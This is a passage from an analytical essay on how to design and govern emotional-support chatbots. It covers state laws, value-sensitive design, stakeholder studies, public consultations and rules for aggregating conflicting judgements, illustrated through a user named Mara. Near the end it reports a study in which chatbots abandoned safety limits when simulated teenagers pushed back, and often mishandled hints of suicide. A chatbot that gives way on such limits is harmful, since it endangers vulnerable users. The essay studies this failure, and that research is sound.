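California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acted on this worry in October 2025. Hours after signing a law with milder rules, he vetoed a stricter chatbot bill for minors because it might unintentionally have led to a total ban for them, Newsday reported. In 2026, California also rejected SB 903, which *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes as a ban on advertising chatbots as therapy, with added rules for AI in formal care.

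Supporters of strict rules reply that a bad service isn't acceptable just because its users have no alternative. In Illinois House Democrats' *rep barbara hernandez backs ai healthcare reform bill* (2025), Representative Barbara Hernandez compares an unqualified mental health provider to someone who diagnoses stomach pain while pretending to have medical training. People without alternatives are the least able to stop using a harmful product, so they need protection more than others do.

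That is a good reply when a product deceives or harms people. It is much weaker when a product is clearly identified as a chatbot and has been shown to help, because the Illinois act makes no exception for products with good evidence. Supporters could add that people in Illinois can still use general chatbots. But a person might then replace a tool built around a tested method with one that has no stated method, which would conflict with the law's safety purpose.

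Utah chose a middle course by permitting mental health chatbots under certain conditions, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before use, after seven days away and whenever the user asks. Companies may not sell users' health information or target advertising based on what they type, and they gain a legal defence if they file a safety policy. These rules barely restrict what the product offers people who depend on it, but they also do little to ensure that it works.

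Whether strict rules deprive people of support they need is partly a question of fact, but lawmakers have provided for very little evidence to be collected on it. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and it limits the reports to that information. The reports will therefore show how often chatbots displayed a crisis number, but not whether users called it or closed the app without telling anyone.

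## Asking stakeholders and negotiating their values

A company can ask people what they want from a chatbot before it builds one, rather than learning it later from lawsuits and Senate hearings. If the answers change what it builds, asking also gives people a little of the shared power that Allen thinks justice requires. Since the 1990s, designers have had a method for this called value-sensitive design, in which they identify stakeholders' values and build them into a technology from the start.

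### Three kinds of investigation

CAIS's *Designing Value Sensitive AI* (2026), from a German internet research centre, divides the method into three kinds of investigation: conceptual, empirical and technical.

In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system affects and which values are at stake. Batya Friedman, the information scientist who began developing the method, includes indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system but never use it. The designers therefore consider Mara's sister from the start, although she will never rate a reply. They also have to define a word like "support", because a loose definition would cover both comforting Mara and agreeing with her.

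In the empirical investigation, designers ask stakeholders what they value. They might interview people who have written to a chatbot after a family quarrel, and relatives on the other side of such a quarrel. They can also watch what people do, but behaviour is easy to misread. *VSD in Practice*, a teaching guide from Northeastern University, points out that visitors may spend a long time on a website because they are lost. Mara's hour with a chatbot at night could be misread in the same way.

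The technical investigation examines how particular features help or hinder a value. A chatbot that remembers everything Mara has said about her sister can give Mara more personal replies, but it also stores private details about the sister, who never agreed to that. Designers then revisit their definitions and interviews in light of what they have learned, and may repeat this process several times.

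Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that the method has no ethical theory of its own. Interviews can show that users value loyalty and clinicians value candour, but not which of these the company ought to build in or how much of one to give up for the other. Concluding that the system should do something just because stakeholders value it is the move from *is* to *ought* that Hume criticised. Stakeholders can also want bad things, such as a chatbot that helps them spy on a partner.

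Friedman's method gives special weight to human welfare, dignity and justice, so it isn't completely neutral. That weighting is enough to turn down the jealous partner, but it doesn't help much with Mara, because everyone who disagrees about her reply can claim to be protecting her welfare.

### From values to a script

*The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2024) turned these ideas into a workshop for teams that build chatbots and voice assistants. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) had already followed the tenets of value-sensitive design in a framework for deciding whether and how to release conversational models, so the 2024 paper's claim that nobody had specifically applied the approach to conversational systems isn't quite right. Unlike the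 release framework, though, the workshop starts before a model exists.

One group in the workshop is the team responsible for the chatbot, including developers, designers and managers. The other is made up of outsiders, such as future users, experts and members of the public. In each of three activities, the groups first work separately and then meet to make a shared artefact that both can understand and the team can build from.

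The first artefact is a map from what people need to what the technology can do. The outsiders write short scenarios about using the chatbot, and the team lists its capabilities, using metaphors where technical terms would confuse people. Nobody asks the outsiders to name their values yet, because people often can't name them on demand. Then everyone matches scenarios to capabilities on cards. If Mara took part, she might write, "It's one in the morning, I'm furious with my sister and I want someone on my side." The team could match that with a capability to comfort people or help them put their case. If she wrote, "I want to know why she cancelled," the card would stay unmatched, because no chatbot can tell her that. The canvas has a space for unmatched cards, so the group would have to discuss hers.

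The second artefact is an agreed list of requirements. The outsiders name the values behind each pair of cards, note whether each value came from them or from the team, and rank the values. Meanwhile, the team turns the pairs into requirements that mention the situation, the capability and the value. A requirement for Mara might read: "When a user is angry with someone who isn't there, comfort the user without stating the other person's motive."

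The group then puts the requirements through an exercise called value dams and flows. In earlier value-sensitive design research, strong opposition from even a few stakeholders could block a feature (a dam), while support from many could let it through (a flow). If strong opposition from 10% were enough to block a feature, a rule that calls an ambulance without the user's consent could fail even with 80% support. This protects minorities, but choosing the threshold is itself a value judgement. Sadek and colleagues instead have the group discuss the tensions and decide together which requirements pass.

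The third artefact is a set of flowcharts, transcripts and notes from trial conversations. Both groups write flowcharts for the same scenarios, using standard conversation patterns. They then act out each other's versions and discuss the tone, content and personality. Here Mara could object that "Did she give a reason?" sounds like a cross-examination, and someone could suggest a gentler question.

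The best feature of Sadek and colleagues' framework is probably that it gives people particular sentences to discuss. People can agree that a chatbot should be "empathetic" and mean different things, but this is harder when they are looking at a specific reply. The framework's artefacts suit older, scripted chatbots, whose replies a flowchart can fix, better than current large language models, which compose each reply anew. A team would have to turn the transcripts into training examples, written policy or tests, and could lose a good deal in the process. Sadek and colleagues leave language models to future work.

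They also accept that the framework doesn't fully deal with conflicts between values or differences in power between participants. A requirement passes when the group reaches consensus. If the group includes a manager, two of the manager's staff and a lonely user whom the company is paying to attend, consensus may mean that the user stopped objecting. The framework also has no rule for what happens if the group doesn't reach consensus, which was Manders-Huits's complaint.

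The 2024 version only planned an evaluation. In the published version, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2025) report, based on workshops, interviews and a survey, that creators became more sensitive to values, users felt empowered, collaboration improved, and the prototypes embodied the intended values. The HIVE CAI Research Lab, which Sadek now directs, reports in *Human Interactions, Values, and Experiences with Conversational AI* that users rated the prototypes 50% better aligned with the creators' intended values than a control prototype, and 60% better aligned with their own values.

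The comparison was fairly demanding. According to a project page Sadek wrote while the evaluation was under way, the control was also designed collaboratively, but without the framework, so the gain shouldn't come just from involving users. The percentages are hard to interpret because the lab gives neither the rating scale nor the number of raters. On a five-point scale, a rise from 2 to 3 is a 50% improvement, and so is a rise from 3 to 4.5.

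The practitioners in the workshops were also working on a fictional case, and the survey measured whether a prototype seemed to fit people's values, not whether it helped anyone. On the VSCA Framework's promotional site, *Design Conversational AI that Aligns with People's Values*, one user says, "My values were really shining through during the whole process." That user evidently found taking part satisfying, but a chatbot that prompted this comment could still respond poorly to someone having a bad night.

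### What people asked for

Three studies have asked people about emotional support in particular. In the first, 17 Americans with diagnosed depression tried Zenny, a chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4o, during interviews. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies five values from those interviews: informational support, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and crisis management. The journal version, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), lists four values and pairs them with harms and recommendations, in effect giving designers a checklist.

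| Value | What could go wrong | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Informational support | False information, or advice that ignores a person's circumstances | Warn about errors, encourage cross-checking, ask follow-up questions |
| Emotional support | Overreliance and isolation, or comfort that feels thin beside a person's | Encourage human contact and be clear about the chatbot's limits |
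| Personalisation | More sensitive data to leak or misuse | Protect the data and let users control what the chatbot stores |
| Privacy | Users don't realise how much the chatbot infers about them | Explain what it collects and infers, and let users opt out |

Crisis management no longer appears on the checklist. Participants had tried Zenny in up to four imagined situations: setting small goals, telling a trusted person about their depression, getting out of the house, and changing therapists. None of these is a crisis, so the study could reveal little about how people want a chatbot to behave in one. A company that used only this checklist would find nothing in it about the suicidal man who asks not to be referred, and would be wrong to conclude that people with depression don't care how a chatbot responds to him.

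The study is more informative about ordinary support. One participant remembered ChatGPT telling her that around 80% of people with borderline personality disorder die by suicide, which is far too high. Another, who has fibromyalgia, couldn't follow the advice to stay active. Like the people interviewed for *The Typing Cure*, several participants liked being able to talk without fear of judgement, and one called it "having a peer support person in your pocket". They also insisted that a chatbot can't replace people.

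Based on that, Yoo and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could occasionally ask whether the user has been in touch with family or friends, and gently encourage it. The participants did not design this feature themselves. Mara has just quarrelled with her sister on the phone, so the question would be clumsy at one in the morning, though perhaps kind the following week.

One participant suggested instead that Zenny begin by asking users what their values are. That would move some of the negotiation from the workshop into each conversation. But the study also found that people wanted tailored advice while holding back the details that tailoring requires. They worried about companies selling the information, and about stigma if it got out.

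Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2026), in *Words are not enough*, studied carers in the UK. Ten carers and seven mental health professionals tried ChatGPT-3.5 in three focus groups, one each on dementia, neurodiversity and grief, and nearly all then gave individual interviews. The researchers mixed carers with professionals so that the two groups could respond to each other.

The five themes were listening, communication beyond words, trust, access and ethics, and people's worldviews. Within each theme, participants wanted conflicting things. One carer disliked a professional tone because it felt distant, but Vafafar and colleagues cite research suggesting that a therapist who is always pleasant may help a client avoid difficult feelings. One carer valued the silences in therapy, but another said you assume an AI has broken when it goes silent.

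The most useful conflict is between two concerns held by the same carer, who worried that people with emotional problems might harm or kill themselves, but also said that a chatbot which connected you to the police or an ambulance without permission would destroy your trust in it. Vafafar and colleagues conclude from the first concern that chatbots need strong crisis safeguards, and from the second that fear of unwanted data sharing erodes trust and autonomy. Both conclusions are fair, but they don't tell a designer what the chatbot should do when protecting a user would mean contacting emergency services without permission. Asking more carers probably wouldn't settle this, because more of them would want both the safeguards and the user's consent.

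The third study, *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), was about self-clones, chatbots that imitate how the user thinks and talks. The researchers interviewed 16 mental health professionals and six prospective users. They included the users because experts alone might overemphasise clinical caution or make assumptions that don't match what users want.

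Several users wanted the clone to resemble the person they hoped to become rather than copy them exactly. They wanted it to challenge as well as comfort them, and one wanted it to "hold me accountable". In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, over half chose the version of a chatbot that affirmed their views. People interviewed about an imaginary product are calm and thinking ahead, so they report something closer to reflective preferences. They might not welcome the challenge in the middle of a quarrel.

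Still, the users had less influence than the experts. Shirvani and colleagues first built their categories from the expert interviews, then sorted the users' comments mainly into those categories. They found that the comments largely fitted and rarely added anything new, and took this as a sign that the themes were sound. They may be right, and they did adjust a category when a comment fitted badly, but comments tend to fit existing categories when the task is to sort them that way. The researchers also invited the experts to check and correct how the study represented them, but describe no such check for the users. A company that adds a few users to an expert panel could easily give the users less influence in the same way without noticing. An easy test would be to analyse the users' interviews first, at least once.

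### Psychiatry's own method

Psychiatrists have a method for decisions in which values conflict, called values-based practice. Bill Fulford, a psychiatrist and philosopher, developed it to complement evidence-based medicine. In *Essential Values-Based Practice* (2012), Fulford, Ed Peile and Heidi Carroll argue that every clinical decision rests on values as well as facts, but that people tend to notice the values only when they clash. Nearly everyone wants to survive a heart attack, so the values behind treating one go unnoticed. People differ much more about relationships, moods and beliefs, so psychiatrists often face disagreement.

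The method starts from mutual respect, so it excludes values incompatible with respect, such as racism. The clinician needs four skills: noticing the values involved, including the clinician's own; reasoning about them; finding out what people in similar situations tend to value; and communicating well enough to learn what this patient values and to handle conflict. Colleagues from other professions help by noticing what the clinician misses. The clinician and patient then decide together.

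Stakeholders don't have to agree on a ranking of values. In what Fulford calls "dissensus", they keep all of their conflicting values and balance them differently from one case to the next, whereas in a consensus the group adopts one set of values and drops the others.

In Mara's case, the method would begin by separating what people know from what they value. The known facts are two cancelled visits and a quarrel. Nobody in the conversation knows the motive. Mara values loyalty and doesn't want to be treated as a patient. Her sister would presumably want a fair hearing. A clinician may value realistic thinking and human company, and should recognize that valuing human company is partly a view about how to live. The company would have to admit that it also values avoiding lawsuits and keeping Mara's subscription.

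Next, someone would ask Mara what having an ally means to her. She might say, "I just don't want to hear that I'm overreacting." Much of the conflict would disappear, because a chatbot can take her hurt seriously without saying anything about why her sister cancelled. If she instead says she wants to hear that her sister despises her, the conflict is real. Under dissensus, the chatbot could still take a loyal tone tonight, while limiting its claims to what is honest and respectful to her sister. If Mara writes next month that she is thinking of cutting her sister off for good, the chatbot should give more weight to her sister's side, even though nobody's values have changed.

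This is a more promising way to handle her message than a fixed ranking, but it needs someone with the skill and discretion to balance the values. In a clinic, that is a professional who answers to a regulator and sees the patient again, and the patient can argue with them. In Mara's case it would be the model, which can ask her the question well enough but weighs the values as its company trained it to. A rule to "balance the values in play" would give the company more discretion than a rule against guessing at motives, and Mara would find it harder to show that the chatbot had broken it.

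Mutual respect isn't entirely neutral either. In some families, an older sister doesn't owe a younger one an explanation, and a chatbot that gives both sisters' views equal standing departs from that norm. This may well be right, but it means the method depends on a substantive value, and Fulford's process alone doesn't justify that value to someone who rejects it.

### Asking hundreds of people

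Interviews with 17 people can show what matters to someone, but not how many others agree. Three projects have asked much larger groups how a chatbot should behave.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help choose rules for a chatbot. In the project, called *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants voted on short statements and could add their own. Software sorted them into groups that voted alike. The organisers favoured statements that did well in every group, which they measured by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

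C = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is roughly the share of group i that agrees. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. If 95% of one and 50% of the other want a chatbot to take the user's side, C is about 0.48. If 70% of both want it to comfort people before asking questions, C is 0.49. The rule about comfort comes out ahead, although slightly fewer people support it overall.

Anthropic turned the statements into a set of principles, trained a research model on them, and compared it with one trained on the company's own principles. The two sets overlapped by about half, but the public's principles emphasized objectivity and access for disabled people more. The models did about equally well on language and maths tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the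 project, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants answered a question about chatbots in general, and nobody asked them what a chatbot should say to a person who is upset.

OpenAI's 2025 consultation, *Collective alignment*, dealt more directly with a company's rulebook, the Model Spec. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible replies to the same prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the replies according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI proposed changes to the Spec, adopted some, and explained why it held back on others.

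This is a sensible design because people judged actual replies rather than slogans, and the public could see some of what the company refused. But it didn't focus on emotional support. OpenAI published the results in August 2025, weeks after removing GPT-4o and two months before the Spec that put "Respect real-world ties" beyond users' control. The consultation would have been a good place to ask whether users should be able to switch off such a rule.

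In the third project, which OpenAI funded, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to find out which values people think are wiser, instead of which rules they like. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024) describes their method, moral graph elicitation. Five hundred Americans considered prompts the researchers had chosen to be divisive, including one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion and asks what to do.

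Each participant talked to an AI interviewer about how ChatGPT should respond. The interviewer kept asking why until it could write a card describing what the person would pay attention to in that situation. Participants then read stories about someone who moved from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. If enough people said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation. Values with many arrows leading to them, especially from other well-supported values, ranked highest.

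In Mara's case, one card might read "stand by people who have been let down" and another "help people find out what happened before they decide what it means". Participants might agree that the second is wiser than the first when someone is about to end a relationship, but disagree when someone only wants to get through the night. The graph can record both answers because each arrow between values applies to a particular situation, so it keeps some of what Fulford wanted from dissensus.

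Almost nine in ten participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, even though no one had named those people experts beforehand. This is attractive for emotional support because companies would otherwise have to decide in advance how much weight to give lived experience relative to a clinical licence.

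An AI wrote the cards and the stories, and it may have made every value sound more thoughtful than its owner did. A well-told story about someone growing wiser is also rather hard to disagree with. The paper doesn't train a model on the graph, so it can't show that a chatbot built this way would treat the girl any better. Still, of the three projects, this one came closest to emotional support, since the girl is frightened and asking for help.

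### Who is missing, who asks and who can ignore the answer

| Method | Who is missing | Who sets the agenda | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational agent workshops | Anyone the team doesn't invite | The team and its guests, within set exercises | Only the team's own agreement |
| Zenny | People unwilling to confide in AI | Researchers, through four situations | Nothing |
| Carer study | The people receiving care | Researchers, then the focus groups | Nothing |
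| Self-clone study | Users with severe problems or suicidal thoughts | Researchers, then experts | Nothing |
| Values-based practice | People outside the consultation, unless someone speaks for them | Patient and clinician | In a clinic, professional duties; for a chatbot, nothing |
| *Collective Constitutional AI* | People outside the US | Anthropic and its partner, with statements from participants | Nothing; Anthropic adopted one principle |
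| OpenAI's consultation | Most of ChatGPT's users, including teenagers | OpenAI | Nothing; OpenAI adopted some changes |
| Moral graph elicitation | People outside the US | Researchers, through chosen prompts | Nothing |

Mara's sister doesn't clearly fit in any row. Designers following value-sensitive design should include her, but they usually recruit users and experts, because it is hard to find people whose relatives complain about them to chatbots. A team could partly address this by asking users to imagine being the absent person, or by recruiting siblings who have fallen out.

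People in acute distress are also missing, mostly for good reasons. Shirvani and colleagues excluded them for their safety. But in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people at higher risk were less keen on escalation, so a panel of people who are well may approve a crisis rule that people in crisis dislike. Recruiting people who have recovered from a crisis would help, although their views may have changed since.

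The choice of questions can matter more than the number of people asked. None of Zenny's four situations was a crisis, and having a thousand participants work through them would not have changed that. *Collective Constitutional AI* handled this best, because participants could add statements that nobody at Anthropic had thought of. But people only add what a question brings to mind, and "How should a chatbot behave?" may not make anyone think of a time they were in crisis. A consultation on emotional support could start by asking users which conversations had gone wrong, and base its questions on their answers.

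Seventeen interviews should not bind a company, and a thousand Americans have no obvious right to decide what a chatbot says to Umar in Nigeria. The company also remains liable for the result, which gives it a fair reason to make the final decision. It could still commit to a procedure before the consultation by publishing which rules are open to change, promising a reasoned answer to every proposal with broad support, and agreeing to let an outside body check that its answers match what it later releases.

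OpenAI's handling of erotica shows why the promise would have to hold after the consultation ends. One proposal drawn from the public's answers in August 2025 was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research first. Altman announced the feature two months later, and the company eventually shelved it after its expert council objected. OpenAI had consulted both the public and the experts, but neither group could tell how much its answers had influenced the decisions.

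## Acting when disagreement remains

The chatbot will reply to Mara's one a.m. message even if users, designers and clinicians still disagree about what it should say. The company therefore needs a rule for turning their conflicting judgements into one reply. If it doesn't choose one, its training process will determine the rule by default, because preference training combines raters' judgements using a fixed formula.

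### Averaging the scores

Suppose Mara, the company and a clinician each score two replies from 1 to 5. Reply X takes Mara's side completely. Reply Y comforts her without commenting on her sister's motives.

| | Mara | Company | Clinician | Mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Reply Y | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 3 |

The mean favours X. A rule that protects the worst-off judge, by picking the reply whose lowest score is higher, favours Y.

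Which option has the higher mean depends on who scores and how much each score counts. Y wins if the company is left out, averaging 3.5 to X's 3.0, or if the clinician's score counts more than one and a half times as much as each of the others. The mean also gives a point the same value whoever awards it. Mara's extra point for X might reflect a slightly nicer evening, while the clinician's 1 might reflect a real risk of harm, or just strict marking.

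Protecting the worst-off judge only superficially resembles Rawls's concern for the worst-off citizen, because the reply can harm Mara, not a clinician whose advice is rejected. The rule also gives every judge something close to a veto. If the company lowered its score for Y to 1 because it feared a lawsuit, both replies would have a lowest score of 1, and the clinician's objection to X would no longer decide between them.

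Jafari and colleagues objected that averaging their three psychiatrists' scores produced a standard none of them held. The evidence on averaging in training is less discouraging. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. People who rated the same reply disagreed roughly 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven fairly small models to be less toxic, using five ways of handling the disagreement.

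| What the models learned from | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting did worse, perhaps because it discards the minority's ratings, whereas an average still reflects them. Requiring full agreement did worst, perhaps largely because it left only about 15% of the replies to learn from. A company that trained only on replies its clinicians all agreed about would face the same shortage.

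I would not generalize far from these results. The experiment compares ways of making a chatbot less toxic, a goal nearly everyone shares, so a company can't use it to decide which method would be fair to Mara and her sister, who want different things. The results do suggest that the choice of raters affects a model's manner, since models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.

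### A vote that goes round in a circle

Voting avoids the problem of comparing one person's points with another's, because each party only has to rank the replies.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agree | Question | Refer |
| Clinician | Question | Refer | Agree |
| Company | Refer | Agree | Question |

The company's ranking is a little odd but plausible, because a referral protects it from lawsuits and agreeing with Mara keeps her subscribed, while asking her a question does neither.

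Agreeing beats questioning by two votes to one, because the user and the company prefer it. Questioning beats referring by the same margin, with the votes of the user and the clinician. But referring beats agreeing, also by two to one, because the clinician and the company prefer it. Whichever reply the chatbot sends, a majority would prefer another one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

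An instruction to let the stakeholders vote is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the order of the votes. If the company first holds a vote between two replies and then a vote between the winner and the third, whichever reply it holds back for the second round always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, even though everyone else votes.

Counting points doesn't help either. In a Borda count, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, so here every reply gets three points. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that standard preference training ranks replies the way a Borda count does. A reward model fitted to these votes would give all three replies the same score and predict a 50–50 split on every pair, when the actual split is always two to one. Whatever else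 shaped the model, such as the text it first learned from, would then determine the choice.

The circle depends on how the voters rank the replies and on who gets a vote. If the company preferred questioning to agreeing, questioning would beat both other replies. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that circles can't occur when the options lie along a line and every voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite. The replies, from most to least accommodating, are agree, question and refer, and only the company breaks Black's condition, by preferring both ends to the middle. Nobody voted on excluding Mara's sister, but giving her a vote would also break the circle. If she shared the clinician's ranking, questioning would tie with agreeing and beat referring by three to one, so no reply would defeat it.

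Circles should be fairly rare with only three replies. If three people ranked them at random, a circle would occur once in 18 times. But a chatbot can write thousands of different replies to Mara. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no circle, and that with at least three raters a circle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows. The chance that some reply beats all the others also shrinks, and with three raters it roughly halves each time the number of replies quadruples. These proofs assume that people's rankings are substantially random, but real rankings are less random than that. For example, hardly anyone ranks an insult first.

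Liu and colleagues see more promise in a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write replies that people prefer to a rival model's. When no reply beats all the others, the best strategy is to choose among them at random. The chatbot would agree with Mara, question her or refer her, each a third of the time. Each party's preferred reply would be equally likely, but Mara would get only one reply each time she wrote. If she sent the same message twice, she might hear first that her sister was heartless and then that nobody could know whether she was.

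### Juries of predicted people

Averaging people's judgments or taking a vote produces a result that doesn't show who disagreed. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed a method that does. They first train a model to predict how each person in a set of raters would judge something new. The builder then decides the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, or a certain number of seats for people often targeted by online abuse. The system draws matching raters at random and predicts their verdicts. It repeats the draw many times and reports the typical result, along with who dissented. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

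A jury for Mara's message might include four people who have written to a chatbot after a family quarrel, four relatives from the other side of such quarrels, and four clinicians. If the jury preferred the questioning reply by eight to four, with all four people like Mara opposed, the company could still send that reply, but it would know that it had overruled the jurors most like the user.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxic online comments. They asked 18 online community moderators to choose juries, and the moderators gave non-White people 2.9 times as many seats as they implicitly had in the original data. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the decisions. The system's predictions of individual jurors' verdicts were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one verdict for everybody.

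The method makes the choice of jury explicit, but someone still has to make that choice. A company could try juries until one approved the reply it already wanted, so an outside body would need to see who is on the jury before it gives a verdict. The jurors' judgments are also only predictions of what people would say, so no juror can ask Mara what she meant or reconsider after hearing from her sister.

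Allocating jury seats by race, age or gender may not capture the disagreements that matter here. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared jury learning with newer methods on five sets of ratings. Jury learning often came second, but did much worse on toxicity, the task Gordon and colleagues had designed it for. Raters' demographics predicted little in one set, on the safety of chatbot conversations, but age predicted a good deal in another, on conversations between doctors and patients. Allocating seats by outlook might work better for emotional support. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to declare their approach before they rate anything, which would let a company put someone like psychiatrist A and someone like psychiatrist C on the same jury.

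### Three kinds of pluralism

A jury still reaches a single verdict, whereas *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect several views in what it writes.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If x is Mara's message, the window is

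W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x},

and the model should cover all of W(x) in one reply. It might tell Mara that some people would be furious, others would ring and ask, and others would wait a week. That is useful to someone deciding what to do, but Mara asked for an ally and would get a panel discussion. The definition also relies heavily on the word "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if many people would agree with it. By the second test, "She cancelled because you don't matter to her" could get in. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a test of this kind of pluralism measures the views of whoever judged the answers reasonable, so its makers should state who that was.

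A steerable model adopts the perspective the user specifies, such as that of a loyal friend or a blunt aunt. This suits emotional support better because Mara gets one voice, which she chooses herself. Someone must still decide which perspectives to offer, and Sorensen and colleagues expect users to customise the model within guardrails.

The third kind, distributional pluralism, means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half of adults would agree with Mara, the chatbot would agree with her half the time. That could help a researcher simulate a survey, but the answer Mara gets would again depend on chance, and the chatbot would repeat bad advice as often as the population gives it.

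Models have not been very good at covering a range of views on health. In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on health questions that divide people, such as whether to refuse a vaccine. On the Overton test, the best result covered only 41% of the relevant values. Asking a model to include diverse views mostly worked better than consulting several models trained on different communities. The role-based method in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) raised coverage on a general test from 22% to 30%. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to offer several perspectives by itself, which would at least be simpler to run.

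Newer models would probably score higher on these tests, but the tests give higher scores to replies that mention more values and don't measure whether a reply helped. For someone in distress, a reply that mentions seven values could easily be worse than one that mentions two.

### Floors, defaults and settings

A company could give different parties different decisions instead of blending everyone's judgement into each reply. Lawmakers and clinicians would set minimum protections that no setting or company choice may remove. Companies would set the defaults, and users would adjust the rest.

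With a floor, unlike an average, a reply's strengths can't make up for a score below the minimum. If no reply may score below 2 with the clinician, reply X is ruled out even though Mara gave it a 5. Unlike the rule that protects the worst-off judge, a floor can also limit the grounds for a veto, so that the clinician could block a reply for being dangerous but not for being sentimental.

| | Who decides | What it would control for Mara | What people would dispute |
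|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Lawmakers and clinicians | No encouragement of self-harm, a response to signs of suicide risk, no pretending to be human | Whether "the only one I talk to" is a sign of risk |
| Default | The company | Comfort first, then a question about the sister's reasons; therapy mentioned at most once | Whether a default that few people change leaves them a real choice |
| Setting | Mara | A loyal tone, no talk of therapy | Whether she can also have the chatbot state her sister's motives as fact |

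One way to settle disputes about the boundary is to ask whom a protection is for. Mara can switch off the suggestion of therapy because that protection exists for her own sake, but she can't give up a protection that exists for her sister. On this view, the ban on stating the sister's motives belongs in the floor, even though it concerns honesty more than clinical safety. The company could commit to the ban as a floor of its own rather than leave it to legislation, since a law against unfounded remarks about relatives would be absurd.

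The principle is harder to apply when a protection is for users themselves but the danger it addresses affects their choice to waive it. Depression, for example, may influence a suicidal man's decision to switch off crisis messages. The principle is even harder to apply to reliance on the system. The widower made an informed choice, so the principle lets him waive OpenAI's rule about real-world ties. Someone whose wish for more conversation grew out of months of conversation has a weaker claim to waive it, but a settings page offers no easy way to tell the two users apart.

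Clinicians seem able to agree on at least some minimum standards. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, all three raters gave the same rating in 336 of 450 judgements, and they gave three different ratings only once. Because the raters shared an employer and a rubric, their agreement supports only a narrow set of minimum standards, such as noticing signs of risk and asking about them, rather than putting everything a clinician might recommend beyond users' control.

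A written floor also protects users only if the model follows it. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios from clinicians. In half of the test conditions, they told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and instructed it to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. With the instruction, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But when a teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots still failed to respond properly 52% of the time.

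The instruction worked well on the problem it mentioned but not at all on hints of suicide, even though most people would consider handling those hints the more important minimum requirement. An AI played the teenagers and another AI did the scoring, so the exact percentages may not hold in real conversations, but the gap between the two results is too wide to dismiss.

Mock and colleagues also had the simulated teenagers push back when a chatbot set a limit. Without the special instruction, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse then rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and this happened with more than 80% of the chatbots. Giving way is sometimes right, but a model that has learned only to be accommodating can't distinguish limits users may change from limits they may not. The chatbot should stop bringing up therapy if Mara says for the second time that she doesn't want to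 hear about it, but it should not give way when a 15-year-old asks for the second time how much of a parent's medication to take.

### Instructions from an earlier self

Mara could use her settings to restrain herself. Patients can already do something similar with a psychiatric advance directive. While they have the capacity to make decisions, they say how others should treat them in a later crisis. They might refuse a particular drug, name a hospital or appoint someone to decide for them.

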